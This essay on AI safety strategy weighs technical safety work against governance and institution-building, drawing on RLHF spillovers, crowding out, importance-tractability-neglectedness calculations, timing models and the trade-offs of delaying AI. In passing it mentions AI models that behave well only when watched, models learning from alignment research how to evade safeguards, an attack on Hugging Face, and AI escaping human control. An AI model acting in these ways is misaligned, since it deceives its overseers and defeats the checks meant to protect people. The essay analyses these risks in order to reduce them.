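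Institutional and technical work also overlap in practice. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits technical teams at the American and British government institutes with having "materially improved the security of our systems". This comes from a passage thanking partners, so it isn't an independent measurement, but it shows that public bodies produced work the company's engineers could use.

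Voice fraud looks more like the case where either kind of work is enough. A bank can buy software that detects cloned voices, or it can require staff to call customers back on a known number before moving money. If the callback rule works, the software adds little. Similarly, an amateur who wants to make a dangerous virus might fail because the AI model refuses to help, or because the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. In such cases, it makes sense to have both safeguards only because neither is perfect.

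Institutions and AI capabilities can also complement each other. A model that predicts toxicity is more valuable if medical regulators know how to judge its predictions. People who support institutional work in order to slow AI down should expect some of it to have the opposite effect.

### When safety research improves the product

Technical safety work can also speed up capabilities work through spillovers, which are benefits to people the work wasn't meant for. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers took up the method to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It also turned erratic text generators into assistants that follow instructions,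 which companies needed to be able to sell them.

Critics conclude that RLHF accelerated what its inventors were worried about. Defenders answer that companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions and would soon have found a similar method, and that researchers learned a great deal about controlling real systems along the way. This dispute can't be fully settled, because nobody can rerun the years before ChatGPT without RLHF. The method's later history is easier to trace. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and concludes that the method had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice.

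*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks rose with their general capabilities, and found that many did. A model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements, for instance, so a benchmark for truthfulness may partly measure knowledge. Developers could then present gains in general capabilities as progress on safety. Such gains are still useful, since a false medical answer can hurt someone whatever its cause. But companies will pursue them anyway, so charitable money does more for the properties that don't improve as models get stronger.

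Spillovers have probably become more likely since the field's early years. In the same genealogy, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the developments counted in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. An essay on what it means for an agent to have goals rarely helps anyone ship a product, but an experiment on a current model might do so within months.

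Safety research can also increase danger without advancing capabilities. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses users who respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The classic example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Similarly, an AI developer might release a more capable model because RLHF had made it seem safe enough.

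The essay builds a small model of a single AI lab. Its simplest version amounts to

P = e^(−C/S), and the lab's expected payoff = P × (C + k)

P is the probability that the AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, C is how capable the lab makes it, and S is the amount of safety work. The constant k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. When S is greater than k, the lab maximizes its expected payoff by choosing C = S − k.

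Let k be 1. With two units of safety work, the lab chooses one unit of capability, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61 percent. With four units of safety work, the lab chooses three units of capability, and that chance falls to 47 percent. The extra safety work reduces the risk from each unit of capability, but the lab adds so much capability that the total risk rises. The lab still prefers this result because its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9.

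This result depends on the assumption that more capability always brings the lab proportionally more benefit, which does not hold in every field. In aviation, early improvements in safety probably increased the number of crashes, because nobody would have flown regularly in anything as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, since there was little to gain from flying more recklessly. The essay takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI.

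The model also supports governance work. If a law had kept capability at one unit while safety work doubled from two units to four, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would have risen from 61 to 78 percent instead of falling to 47 percent. Under these assumptions, technical safety and a limit on capabilities are strong complements, because the limit prevents the lab from responding to better safety by increasing capability.

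### Would companies have done the work anyway?

Safety work can also lose its effect through crowding out, in which companies do less of it because outsiders do more. In 2026, some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, used this idea to question much of what safety funders support. Their argument starts with a company that cares only about profit.

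Such a company still has reasons to pay for safety, because a well-behaved model helps its brand and reduces the risk of lawsuits and new regulation. The first dollars spent on safety prevent the most embarrassing failures, and later dollars achieve less. The company therefore keeps spending on safety until another dollar there would bring in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities.

Suppose this point is $100 million a year, and a foundation pays for $10 million of the same work. The company then needs to spend only $90 million to reach the same level. The total stays at $100 million, and the company has $10 million to spend on something else, perhaps capabilities. If the foundation's researchers publish their work, every company that can use it saves money.

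The same reasoning applies to careers. A researcher who joins a company to train models not to take harmful actions may do work that the company would otherwise have hired someone else to do. If so, the researcher's effect is only the difference between their work and what the other person would have done.

The argument allows several exceptions. Companies have little commercial reason to fund research on dangers that customers and courts don't yet notice, so outside money for it displaces little of their own spending. People who care about preventing a catastrophe may also do the work differently, because they won't settle for a better test score while the underlying problem remains. Some companies may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. If a company's safety budget is small, outsiders can't free up enough money to speed up its capabilities work by much.

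Companies don't set real budgets as precisely as the example suggests. Managers can't observe the return on the last dollar they spend on safety, and Anthropic's sudden transfer of engineers that spring didn't look like a fine adjustment.

Work outside the companies can also attract company money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project. They might have spent the same money on their own safety teams, and Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each of them gave. But a public programme gave them a reason to pay for research that others can use. A new testing method can similarly attract company money if customers or regulators start to expect every developer to use it.

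The argument is therefore strongest for work that closely resembles what a company would do within the next few months, and weak for most work on institutions. If a foundation declined to fund an independent regulator, or a labour survey that might show how many jobs an AI company's products eliminate, no AI company would pay for it instead.

### Alarm as a thermostat

The second half of the argument is that public alarm acts like a thermostat, pulling safety effort back towards a certain level whenever it drifts away. Visible failures make companies, governments and voters more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety through spending or regulation. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and effort falls.

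If this is right, a foundation could pay for safety work that no company would have done and still achieve little in the long run, because the visible failures it prevented would have alarmed others and prompted them to act. This effect works through politics and public opinion, so it is separate from crowding out in company budgets. It hardly applies to some kinds of work, such as research on how to verify compliance with a treaty or on ambitious methods for aligning much stronger systems, because they do little to change how many failures the public sees today.

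The thermostat responds to the failures people notice rather than to the actual danger, a serious defect that its proponents acknowledge. If a model behaves well whenever someone is watching, people will relax too early. The mechanism also works only for failures that people survive.

On this account, OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind what its increasingly capable models required, which led to the July attack on Hugging Face. The alarm that followed gave every developer a stronger commercial reason to invest in security. However, some of that year's largest changes fit the account poorly, because people acted on a forecast without waiting for a public failure. Anthropic began moving its engineers in April, three months before the attack. Coefficient Giving had already doubled its commitments in 2025, and it attributes its later growth to faster AI progress and a possible wave of new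 donors.

Advocates of this view recommend paying for political advocacy, so that someone is ready to turn alarm into policy. They admit that if donors put large sums into campaigns for AI regulation, technology companies will probably spend more on lobbying against it. They still expect advocacy to have some net effect, because lobbying costs the companies money and has diminishing returns, and the public may trust the companies less than their critics. A campaign could still fail, and a badly designed one could provoke more opposition than it overcomes.

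Alarm does not necessarily produce good policy. Eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the most prominent American response was a White House accord that no court can enforce. Frightened legislators may choose the measure that is easiest to explain, or one that a company has drafted to suit itself. People who have spent years on incident reporting or independent testing can offer them something better, but only if someone funded that work before the alarm.

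## How can the value of extra work be compared across fields?

A donor may have to choose between a laboratory that looks for deception in AI models and a team that drafts incident-reporting laws. The better choice depends on marginal value, which is the good that one more dollar or worker does, given what others are already doing. Effective altruists often estimate it with the importance, tractability and neglectedness method. The wiki of the EA Forum, where many of them publish, traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave each factor a formal definition:

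- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The same calculation works for an extra worker. The table applies it to an extra $1 million, using invented numbers.

| | Technical safety | Epistemics |
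|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $500 million | $50 million |
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 100 units | 40 units |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Increase in resources from the extra $1 million | 0.2% | 2% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 unit | 4 units |

On these figures, the extra $1 million does four times as much good in epistemics as in technical safety. The epistemics problem matters less, but the same money is a much larger increase for a small field. This result is sensitive to how much of the problem extra resources would solve. If 1% more resources solved only 0.01% of the epistemics problem, the extra $1 million would do 0.8 units of good there, and it would do more good in technical safety.

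### Logarithmic returns and where they fail

The method is most convenient when tractability stays the same however much a field already spends. That holds only if returns are logarithmic:

share of the problem solved = a + k × ln(R)

R is the total resources that have gone into the problem, and a and k are constants. Each doubling of R solves the same additional share of the problem, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The next dollar adds k/R, so it achieves a tenth as much in a field with ten times the money.

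Cotton-Barratt defends this as a good first approximation for areas that contain many different problems, because people tend to solve the easy and valuable ones first. The history of drug development fits. Spending has grown exponentially, while new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady pace. He concedes that this pattern may have other explanations.

If returns are roughly logarithmic everywhere, fields should differ much less in tractability than in importance or neglectedness. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the same forum, anyone who claims that one problem is 100 times as tractable as another must believe that the first is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a workable plan for the second. The last may be true of some institutional work.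 A donor who doubts that anyone knows how to make a legislature wiser should not assume that doing so is about as tractable as interpretability research.

Returns also aren't logarithmic when a task requires a large minimum amount of work. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000 units, even if the unknown part turns out to be easy. Public agencies often have a similar minimum. Caleb Watney estimates in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would cost about $84 million a year. A tenth of that might pay for a director and an office, but not enough engineers to test one frontier model properly. Below such a threshold,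 the money that completes the agency is worth more than the money that starts it, the opposite of what the logarithmic formula implies.

Small research fields seem to behave differently. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors to a young field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, so four times as many people produced twice as many first-rate ones. In mature fields the number grew more slowly, with the logarithm of the total. A few researchers on a neglected question may therefore be very useful, even though a few inspectors may be nearly useless. The method doesn't work at zero spending, because any increase from zero is an infinite percentage.

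### A deadline

None of the three factors contains a date, although a law that arrives after the disaster it was meant to prevent has lost most of its value. A simple model adds one. Suppose that institutional readiness must rise by G points, that it rises by r points a year, and that a dangerous capability arrives in T years. Then:

margin = T − G/r

A positive margin means that society is ready early, and a negative margin means that it is late. Suppose that G is 10, r is 2 and T is 4. These numbers are invented, and no scale of readiness exists. Society needs five years and has four, so it is one year late. The next table shows how much each quantity would have to change, on its own, for society to be ready just in time, and how much it would have to change if the capability arrived in two years.

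| | T = 4 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin if nothing changes | −1 year | −3 years |
| Rate r that closes the gap | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cut in G that closes the gap | 2 | 6 |
| Delay in T that closes the gap | 1 year | 3 years |

With four years to go, institutions have to improve 25 percent faster. With two years to go, they have to improve two and a half times as fast, which few public bodies have ever managed. These figures understate the speedup needed when reforms are slow, because the model assumes that a higher rate begins at once. If the deadline is four years away and a reform takes two years to have any effect, institutions will have gained four points by then and must gain the other six in the last two years, so r has to reach 3 instead of 2.5. Such a reform contributes nothing if the deadline is only two years away.

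Restraint acts on T by delaying the dangerous capability. Technical safety mostly reduces G, because an agency with a cheap, reliable test for dangerous behaviour has less to work out before it can write a rule. Governance and epistemics mostly raise r, by giving officials the authority to act sooner and the data to notice a problem sooner. These assignments are loose, since a licensing law could delay T and a model bill that legislators can copy reduces G. Epistemic work may also reveal that G was 14 all along, which wouldn't change the true margin but could stop a government from relaxing too early.

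The three changes in each column are equal only in their effect on the margin. If cutting G by two points costs $50 million and raising r to 2.5 costs $200 million, a donor should pay for the cut. A small change can also look worthless if society would still miss the deadline, partly because the example treats T as known. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at the end of any of the next ten years, a society that becomes ready after five years meets six of the ten possible deadlines. Becoming ready a year sooner, or pushing every deadline back by a year, raises that to seven. Each year gained adds ten percentage points to the chance of being ready in time, so there is no single date after which the effort is wasted.

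### A loss that continues

For many harms there is no deadline at all. Voice fraud and badly handled job losses hurt some people every year, and they hurt more when institutions are further behind. Suppose that each year's loss equals the size of the gap. With G at 10 and r at 2, the gap takes five years to close, and the total loss is

G² / (2r) = 100 / 4 = 25 units

Three changes that all just meet the four-year deadline now have very different values.

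| Change | With a deadline in year 4 | Total continuing loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | One year late | 25 |
| Cut G by 2 now | Just in time | 16 |
| Raise r to 2.5 now | Just in time | 20 |
| Cut G by 2 at the end of year 4 | Just in time | 24 |

The late cut protects society from a deadline but prevents only one unit of continuing loss, because people have already suffered nearly all of the harm. Delay also weakens reforms. If institutions speed up to 2.5 points a year only after two years, the total loss is 23.2, and almost two-thirds of the reform's benefit is lost.

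An early cut in G saves more than a higher rate here only because the example stops after one gap. If a new technology later opens a second gap of the same size, a narrow fix for the old problem doesn't help with it, but institutions that learned to improve faster save another five units. After two gaps, the higher rate has saved ten units and the cut nine. Lasting improvements are therefore worth more when new problems keep appearing.

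Delaying a release also changes the value of extra work. If developers postpone the release of harmful systems by a year, institutions can use that year to narrow the gap to eight, and the total loss falls to 16. Postponing the next generation of systems does not reduce losses from the current one.

Many AI dangers, such as cyberattacks, mix the two patterns. A donor who thinks mainly about irreversible catastrophe will value late, specific work far more than one who thinks mainly about fraud or unemployment, even if they agree on every number in the model.

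### Broad work and targeted work

People who want to influence the long-term future have long argued about whether lasting improvements are better than narrow fixes. In his 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead contrasted targeted work on specific challenges with broad work that helps humanity deal with a wide range of them. Improving institutions, coordination and reasoning is broad work. His doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), describes a spectrum, with improving education for talented young people near the broad end and preventing an asteroid strike near the targeted end. He wrote that nobody knew where on the spectrum the best opportunities lay.

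The best-known argument for broad work is Beckstead's thought experiment, quoted in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*. Someone in 1500 reads a story about telephones and wants people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be hopeless, because the reader knows almost nothing about how one could work. Becoming a teacher or resisting political and religious threats to science would make more sense, because it would leave later generations better able to invent the telephone.

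But that reader was more than three and a half centuries early, whereas someone who works on AI can examine current models and talk to the people who build the next ones. According to the same wiki page, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord adds that most of today's existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects) comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century, so work aimed at those technologies should achieve far more than similar efforts in earlier centuries. He also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work.

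His funding point is an argument from neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic and broad work has 10,000 times the money, its importance and tractability together must be 10,000 times as great for an extra dollar to do as much good there. The strength of this argument depends on how the field is defined. The world spends huge sums on schools and courts, but very few people give legislators technical advice about AI. Their work looks neglected as a field of its own, but not as part of "education" or "better government".

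Much institutional work on AI also sits in the middle of Beckstead's spectrum. Watney proposes an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It would be specific to AI but could investigate incidents as different as a cyberattack and a medical failure. This makes it attractive to someone who is confident that AI will cause serious trouble but unsure what kind.

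### When to do the work

In a 2014 essay, Toby Ord argued that an hour of labour can be worth many times more in one decade than in another. One reason to wait is that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that it was the wrong kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other work is better done early, such as correcting a movement's course, acquiring skills or influence, and recruiting people or raising money that will multiply later. Research that must proceed in a fixed sequence of stages may also need an early start, though Ord was least sure of this.

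He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that growth or course-setting could have ten times as much. AI researchers' median estimates for human-level AI were then 2040 to 2050, so he recommended a decade of growth and course-setting before the main effort on specific risks. That decade has now passed, which weakens his reasons for waiting.

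Watney gives a recent example of nearsightedness over a much shorter period. Two or three years ago, he writes, the consensus in AI safety was to include alignment research in the text used to train models, so that they would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because models can learn from it how to evade safeguards. If a law had required the old practice, developers would still have to follow it, even though it is now suspected to be a mistake.

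Cotton-Barratt made the main opposing argument, which Ord later added to his essay. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each of them matters more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared an extra unit of safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with one aimed at its arrival in 20 to 70 years ("later"). He used estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

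| Input | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| How well aimed today's work is for "soon", relative to "later" | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources the "later" problem will receive, relative to "soon" | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done on "later", relative to "soon" | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

If today's work has no effect on how much others do in future, the comparison uses the first three medians:

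value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on the early scenario is then about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is much less likely. Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which work on a problem keeps attracting proportionally more work until the deadline. The ratio of early to later value is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable. He chose the two cases to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

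Changing the inputs can reverse the result as easily as changing the model. If the later problem receives only 1.4 times the resources, as one colleague estimated, the 3.3 falls to 0.46. The inputs are guesses by a few researchers at one institute, most of them made without discussion. They still support one modest conclusion of Cotton-Barratt's, that neither kind of work is likely to be thousands of times more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in either can beat a typical one in the other. The same is probably true of technical safety and governance, for which the sources discussed here contain no better inputs.

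Forecasts of funding are no more reliable than forecasts of AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model from about 2022 that recommends spending more now, cited effective altruist funding growth of roughly 37 percent a year. It named the FTX Foundation as an important funder, but the foundation collapsed with its parent cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022.

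In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80 percent interval runs from three to 100 years away. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to have an effect, such as a book, keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. He therefore thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects, such as building a research field or rising through a government department.

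Shorter forecasts make the discount much steeper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If that is the relevant deadline, a project that matures in 2031 keeps less than half its value. It could still be the right choice, because a slow project worth five times as much as a quick one remains more valuable after losing half its value. Kokotajlo also gives a 10 percent chance that such AI is more than 25 years away.

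### Building capacity before knowing what it is for

Ord cites AI governance as a field that had time to grow. About ten years before Ord wrote, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. By 2026 it had hundreds of practitioners. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe explains why he thought the field was worth building, and his reasons are relevant to how to divide effort.

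The comparison depends first on how AI develops. Someone who expects one system to improve itself rapidly and surpass everybody should concentrate on technical safety and on the few organisations likely to build it. But AI might spread through the economy as electricity did. Dafoe compares this to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, none of which others could have prevented by stopping a single person. If AI harms people in that way, there are many more places to intervene, and existing institutions matter more. Dafoe doesn't choose between these possibilities and recommends a diverse portfolio of work.

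Dafoe also estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the value of governance research lies in the expertise, contacts and credibility that researchers acquire while doing it. He therefore disputes the usual way of valuing such research, which is to ask whether it answered an important question. His example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but no plan written then could have allowed for the personalities, espionage and bargaining of the immediate post-war years. The attempt benefited instead from having people available who understood the weapons and had the trust of those in power. As the founder of a field, Dafoe has reasons to rate field-building highly, and his estimate also counts expertise as valuable before anybody has used it.

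Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI turned a similar idea into a strategy for governments. Bullock (2026) summarises it as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate transformative AI competently if it comes. *Radical Optionality* bases its case partly on the assumption that this capacity takes years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist. Bullock discusses measures such as transparency and reporting rules, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and more technical hiring on the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. In the timing model, these measures raise r before anyone knows G or T.

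The strategy gives up some protection in the near term, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose legislators must choose between two rules, only one of which will suit the systems that eventually arrive. The right rule is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing. If they choose today, they have an even chance of being right, which is worth 50. If they first spend 10 units on building expertise, they will choose correctly 80 percent of the time. But there is a probability q that the danger arrives before they have chosen:

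value of waiting = (1 − q) × 80 − 10

Waiting is better only while q is below 25 percent. If the expertise takes five years to build, waiting is slightly better under Ord's one-in-five chance, at 54 units, while a forecaster who gives even odds should choose a rule today. The example undervalues early rules, because legislators can often amend them, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk duties. It also undervalues Winter and Bullock's approach, since a reporting rule protects people while it informs the government.

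A more political worry is that AI companies may favor this strategy because they can support a promise of strong future regulation now and lobby against it when the time comes. Bullock's interviewer questioned whether the strategy is too convenient for industry and whether the political will for it would exist, and also raised the danger that new powers might end up concentrated in companies or governments. The strategy is much stronger if some early measures are hard to abandon, such as a statutory reporting duty or a permanently funded testing body.

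Watney, who is building a team at Coefficient Giving to fund this kind of work, quotes Winter and Bullock with approval. He looks for measures that help across as many timelines as possible, such as a reserve of engineers with security clearances who can move quickly between AI companies and public service, and an "observatory" that would spend heavily on computing power to test the limits of the strongest models on dangerous tasks under controlled conditions. He expects policy to stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly, as it did when the United States created NASA and two other major science programmes within a year of Sputnik. If he is right, a grant for drafting laws would usually look like a failure in an annual assessment, even if the draft later proved decisive.

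*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments can work out what they need to be able to do across many possible futures, even though they can't accurately compare the risks. Most current preparations are based on ranking threats by likelihood and impact, but planners in US defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection monitor conditions and adapt. Planning around capabilities for AI crises means deciding in advance who will act, and with what authority and expertise. A government can do that without judging whether a cyberattack is more likely than an engineered virus, so it can avoid the comparison that the importance factor requires.

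### Fit, long chains and thin evidence

A ranking of fields has limited use for one person choosing a job. Ord observes that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. If governance is twice as valuable per hour as technical safety, but a gifted programmer would be four times as productive in technical safety, the programmer would do twice as much good there. Averages are more useful to a foundation that can hire many kinds of people. But the foundation still has to consider which capable people are available, and a mediocre project in the top-ranked field may do less good than an excellent one in a lower-ranked field.

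Institutional work also tends to reach its goal through many steps. A better labour survey helps displaced workers only if officials read it, propose a programme, persuade a legislature, find the money and run the programme well. Counting the survey itself, that is six steps. If each has a 70 percent chance of success given the ones before it, the whole chain succeeds 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent if each has an 80 percent chance. Few people can tell a 70 percent chance from an 80 percent one in politics, yet the difference more than doubles the survey's estimated value.

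A long chain of steps is less of a problem when several chains lead to the same effect. The EA Forum's wiki distinguishes the number of steps between an action and its effect from the number of paths connecting them. A survey might also reach workers through unions or state governments. Three independent paths with a 12 percent chance each give a 32 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real paths are seldom independent, since a recession or a hostile administration can block them all at once.

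Better evidence on whether institutional reform works would narrow these ranges, but it is hard to get. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive institutions that don't depend on one forecast, but says it offers no original empirical test of its model. Watney draws on the nuclear age, which produced an international inspectorate, test bans and a hotline between Moscow and Washington. He also notes that it took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric testing, and that at least twice the system depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the inspectorate to see how much it contributed to the world's survival. Safety researchers, by contrast, can quickly repeat an experiment that tests whether a method finds planted flaws in a model.

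Smaller reforms are easier to test. The 2024 study of deepfake complaints, for example, compared two reporting procedures directly. A foundation could test technical advice in a similar way by randomly choosing which legislative offices receive an adviser, then comparing the questions and bills the offices write. It would have its first results within a year or two, in time to change what it funds next.

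## Is it better to strengthen institutions faster or to slow AI development?

In the timing model, delaying a dangerous capability by a year had the same marginal effect as making institutions ready a year sooner. But a delay also postpones the technology's benefits, and it may let a less careful developer catch up. Faster reform avoids both problems, but nobody has a reliable way to speed up a legislature. Slowing AI down also depends on strong institutions, because a government needs inspectors, tests and legal powers to do it.

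### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because too many independent parties could build it and no ban would be completely effective, but that people can still influence which technologies arrive first.

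In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. He also wanted to speed up superintelligence. People would have to face its dangers eventually, he reasoned, and having it early could help with other risks, for example by advising on policy. The same principle can therefore support faster or slower AI development, depending on whether AI is seen mainly as a hazard or as a defence.

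Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to ideas in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They called for "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it. For AI, this means that progress on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace progress on capabilities. A theory of how an AI system's goals form would count as safety progress, even if no company could turn it into a product.

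*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for innovation policy. It suggests delaying or halting technologies that increase a particular risk, and advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is a defensive technology because it protects people from a dangerous virus. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, as brakes do for a car. A substitute does the same job with less risk, and the main precedent is low-emission energy. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which the paper finds is sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the idea but made much the same recommendations.

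This rule requires foresight, which is difficult in AI. A funder applying it before ChatGPT might well have accelerated RLHF as a safety technology and thereby helped create a commercial product.

Laws and agencies don't fit neatly into any of the three versions. Bostrom mentions international cooperation and democratic traditions only briefly, as non-technological developments that help in almost every scenario. But the same reasoning extends easily to laws and agencies. An incident-reporting law, for example, is a kind of defence, and it is most useful if it is in place before any incidents happen.

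### Risk per year and risk per step

The case for slowing AI development depends on how risk builds up. Some risk accumulates over time, since every year brings some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Other risk comes from a one-time transition, such as the first time anyone builds an AI system that could escape human control. Waiting means more years of exposure to the first kind of risk, but the transition may go better if people have had longer to prepare.

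Suppose that the transition carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe today, and that another year of safety work would cut this to 9 percent. Other catastrophes carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, which ends once people have built advanced AI safely. The chance of coming through everything is then:

- without a delay: 0.90
- with a year's delay: 0.999 × 0.91 = 0.909

The delay adds 0.9 percentage points. More generally, if p is the transition risk, b is the yearly risk and d is how much a year's delay cuts p, the delay is worthwhile when

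d > b(1 − p) / (1 − b)

Here the right-hand side is 0.09 points, so a cut of one point is about 11 times as large as it needs to be.

Several changes would reverse the answer. If nobody uses the year for safety work, d is zero and the delay only adds risk. If AI tools that are already publicly available make engineered viruses easier to create, and the yearly risk rises to 2 percent as a result, the delay lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.8 percentage points. A delay could also let a less careful developer reach the transition first. If the transition risk would then be 20 percent, a chance of just over 8 percent of this happening would cancel the gain.

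Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, and how strong a reason this is to hurry depends on whose interests count. In a 2026 essay on restraint, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, describes an analysis by Bostrom (2026) that considers only people alive now. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend and improve their lives, the yearly risk that matters to them is the risk of dying before it arrives. Carlsmith puts this at 0.75 percent, based on about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent, assuming people have an average of 40 years left.

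The table applies these rates to the invented example. The last column assumes each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk.

| Yearly risk | Effect of a one-year delay | Longest delay in which every year is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%: non-AI catastrophe, Carlsmith's round figure | +0.9 points | 22 years |
| 0.75%: death of a living person, Carlsmith's figure | +0.3 points | 4 years |
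| 2.5%: death of a living person, Bostrom's figure | −1.3 points | None |

People who agree about AI could therefore disagree about a delay of 20 years. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a glaring moral omission, and anyone who gives them most of the weight will be closer to the first row. The starting level of transition risk also matters. If it were 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, even Bostrom's figure would justify nine years of delay.

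Some of the risk that builds up over time comes from AI itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the monthly risk of having a model in use from the risk of each step to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so the total risk from the steps stays the same while exposure to the models already in use grows. Slowing down therefore reduces the overall risk only if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

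Gan, an economist, asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline that keeps any capability from arriving more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the lead over a rival. His inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent in its example of development at full speed. In his scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If a lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months.

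Full-speed development would take 18 months, so the deadline allows 30 months in total. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 / 30). In practice, safety research has to be more productive than that, because the lab also needs chips for development.

One policy that works is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development path. Growth in computing power makes this easier. Computing power in the scenario doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for the capabilities research that would otherwise have taken half. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These results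 depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured.

### What growth models leave out

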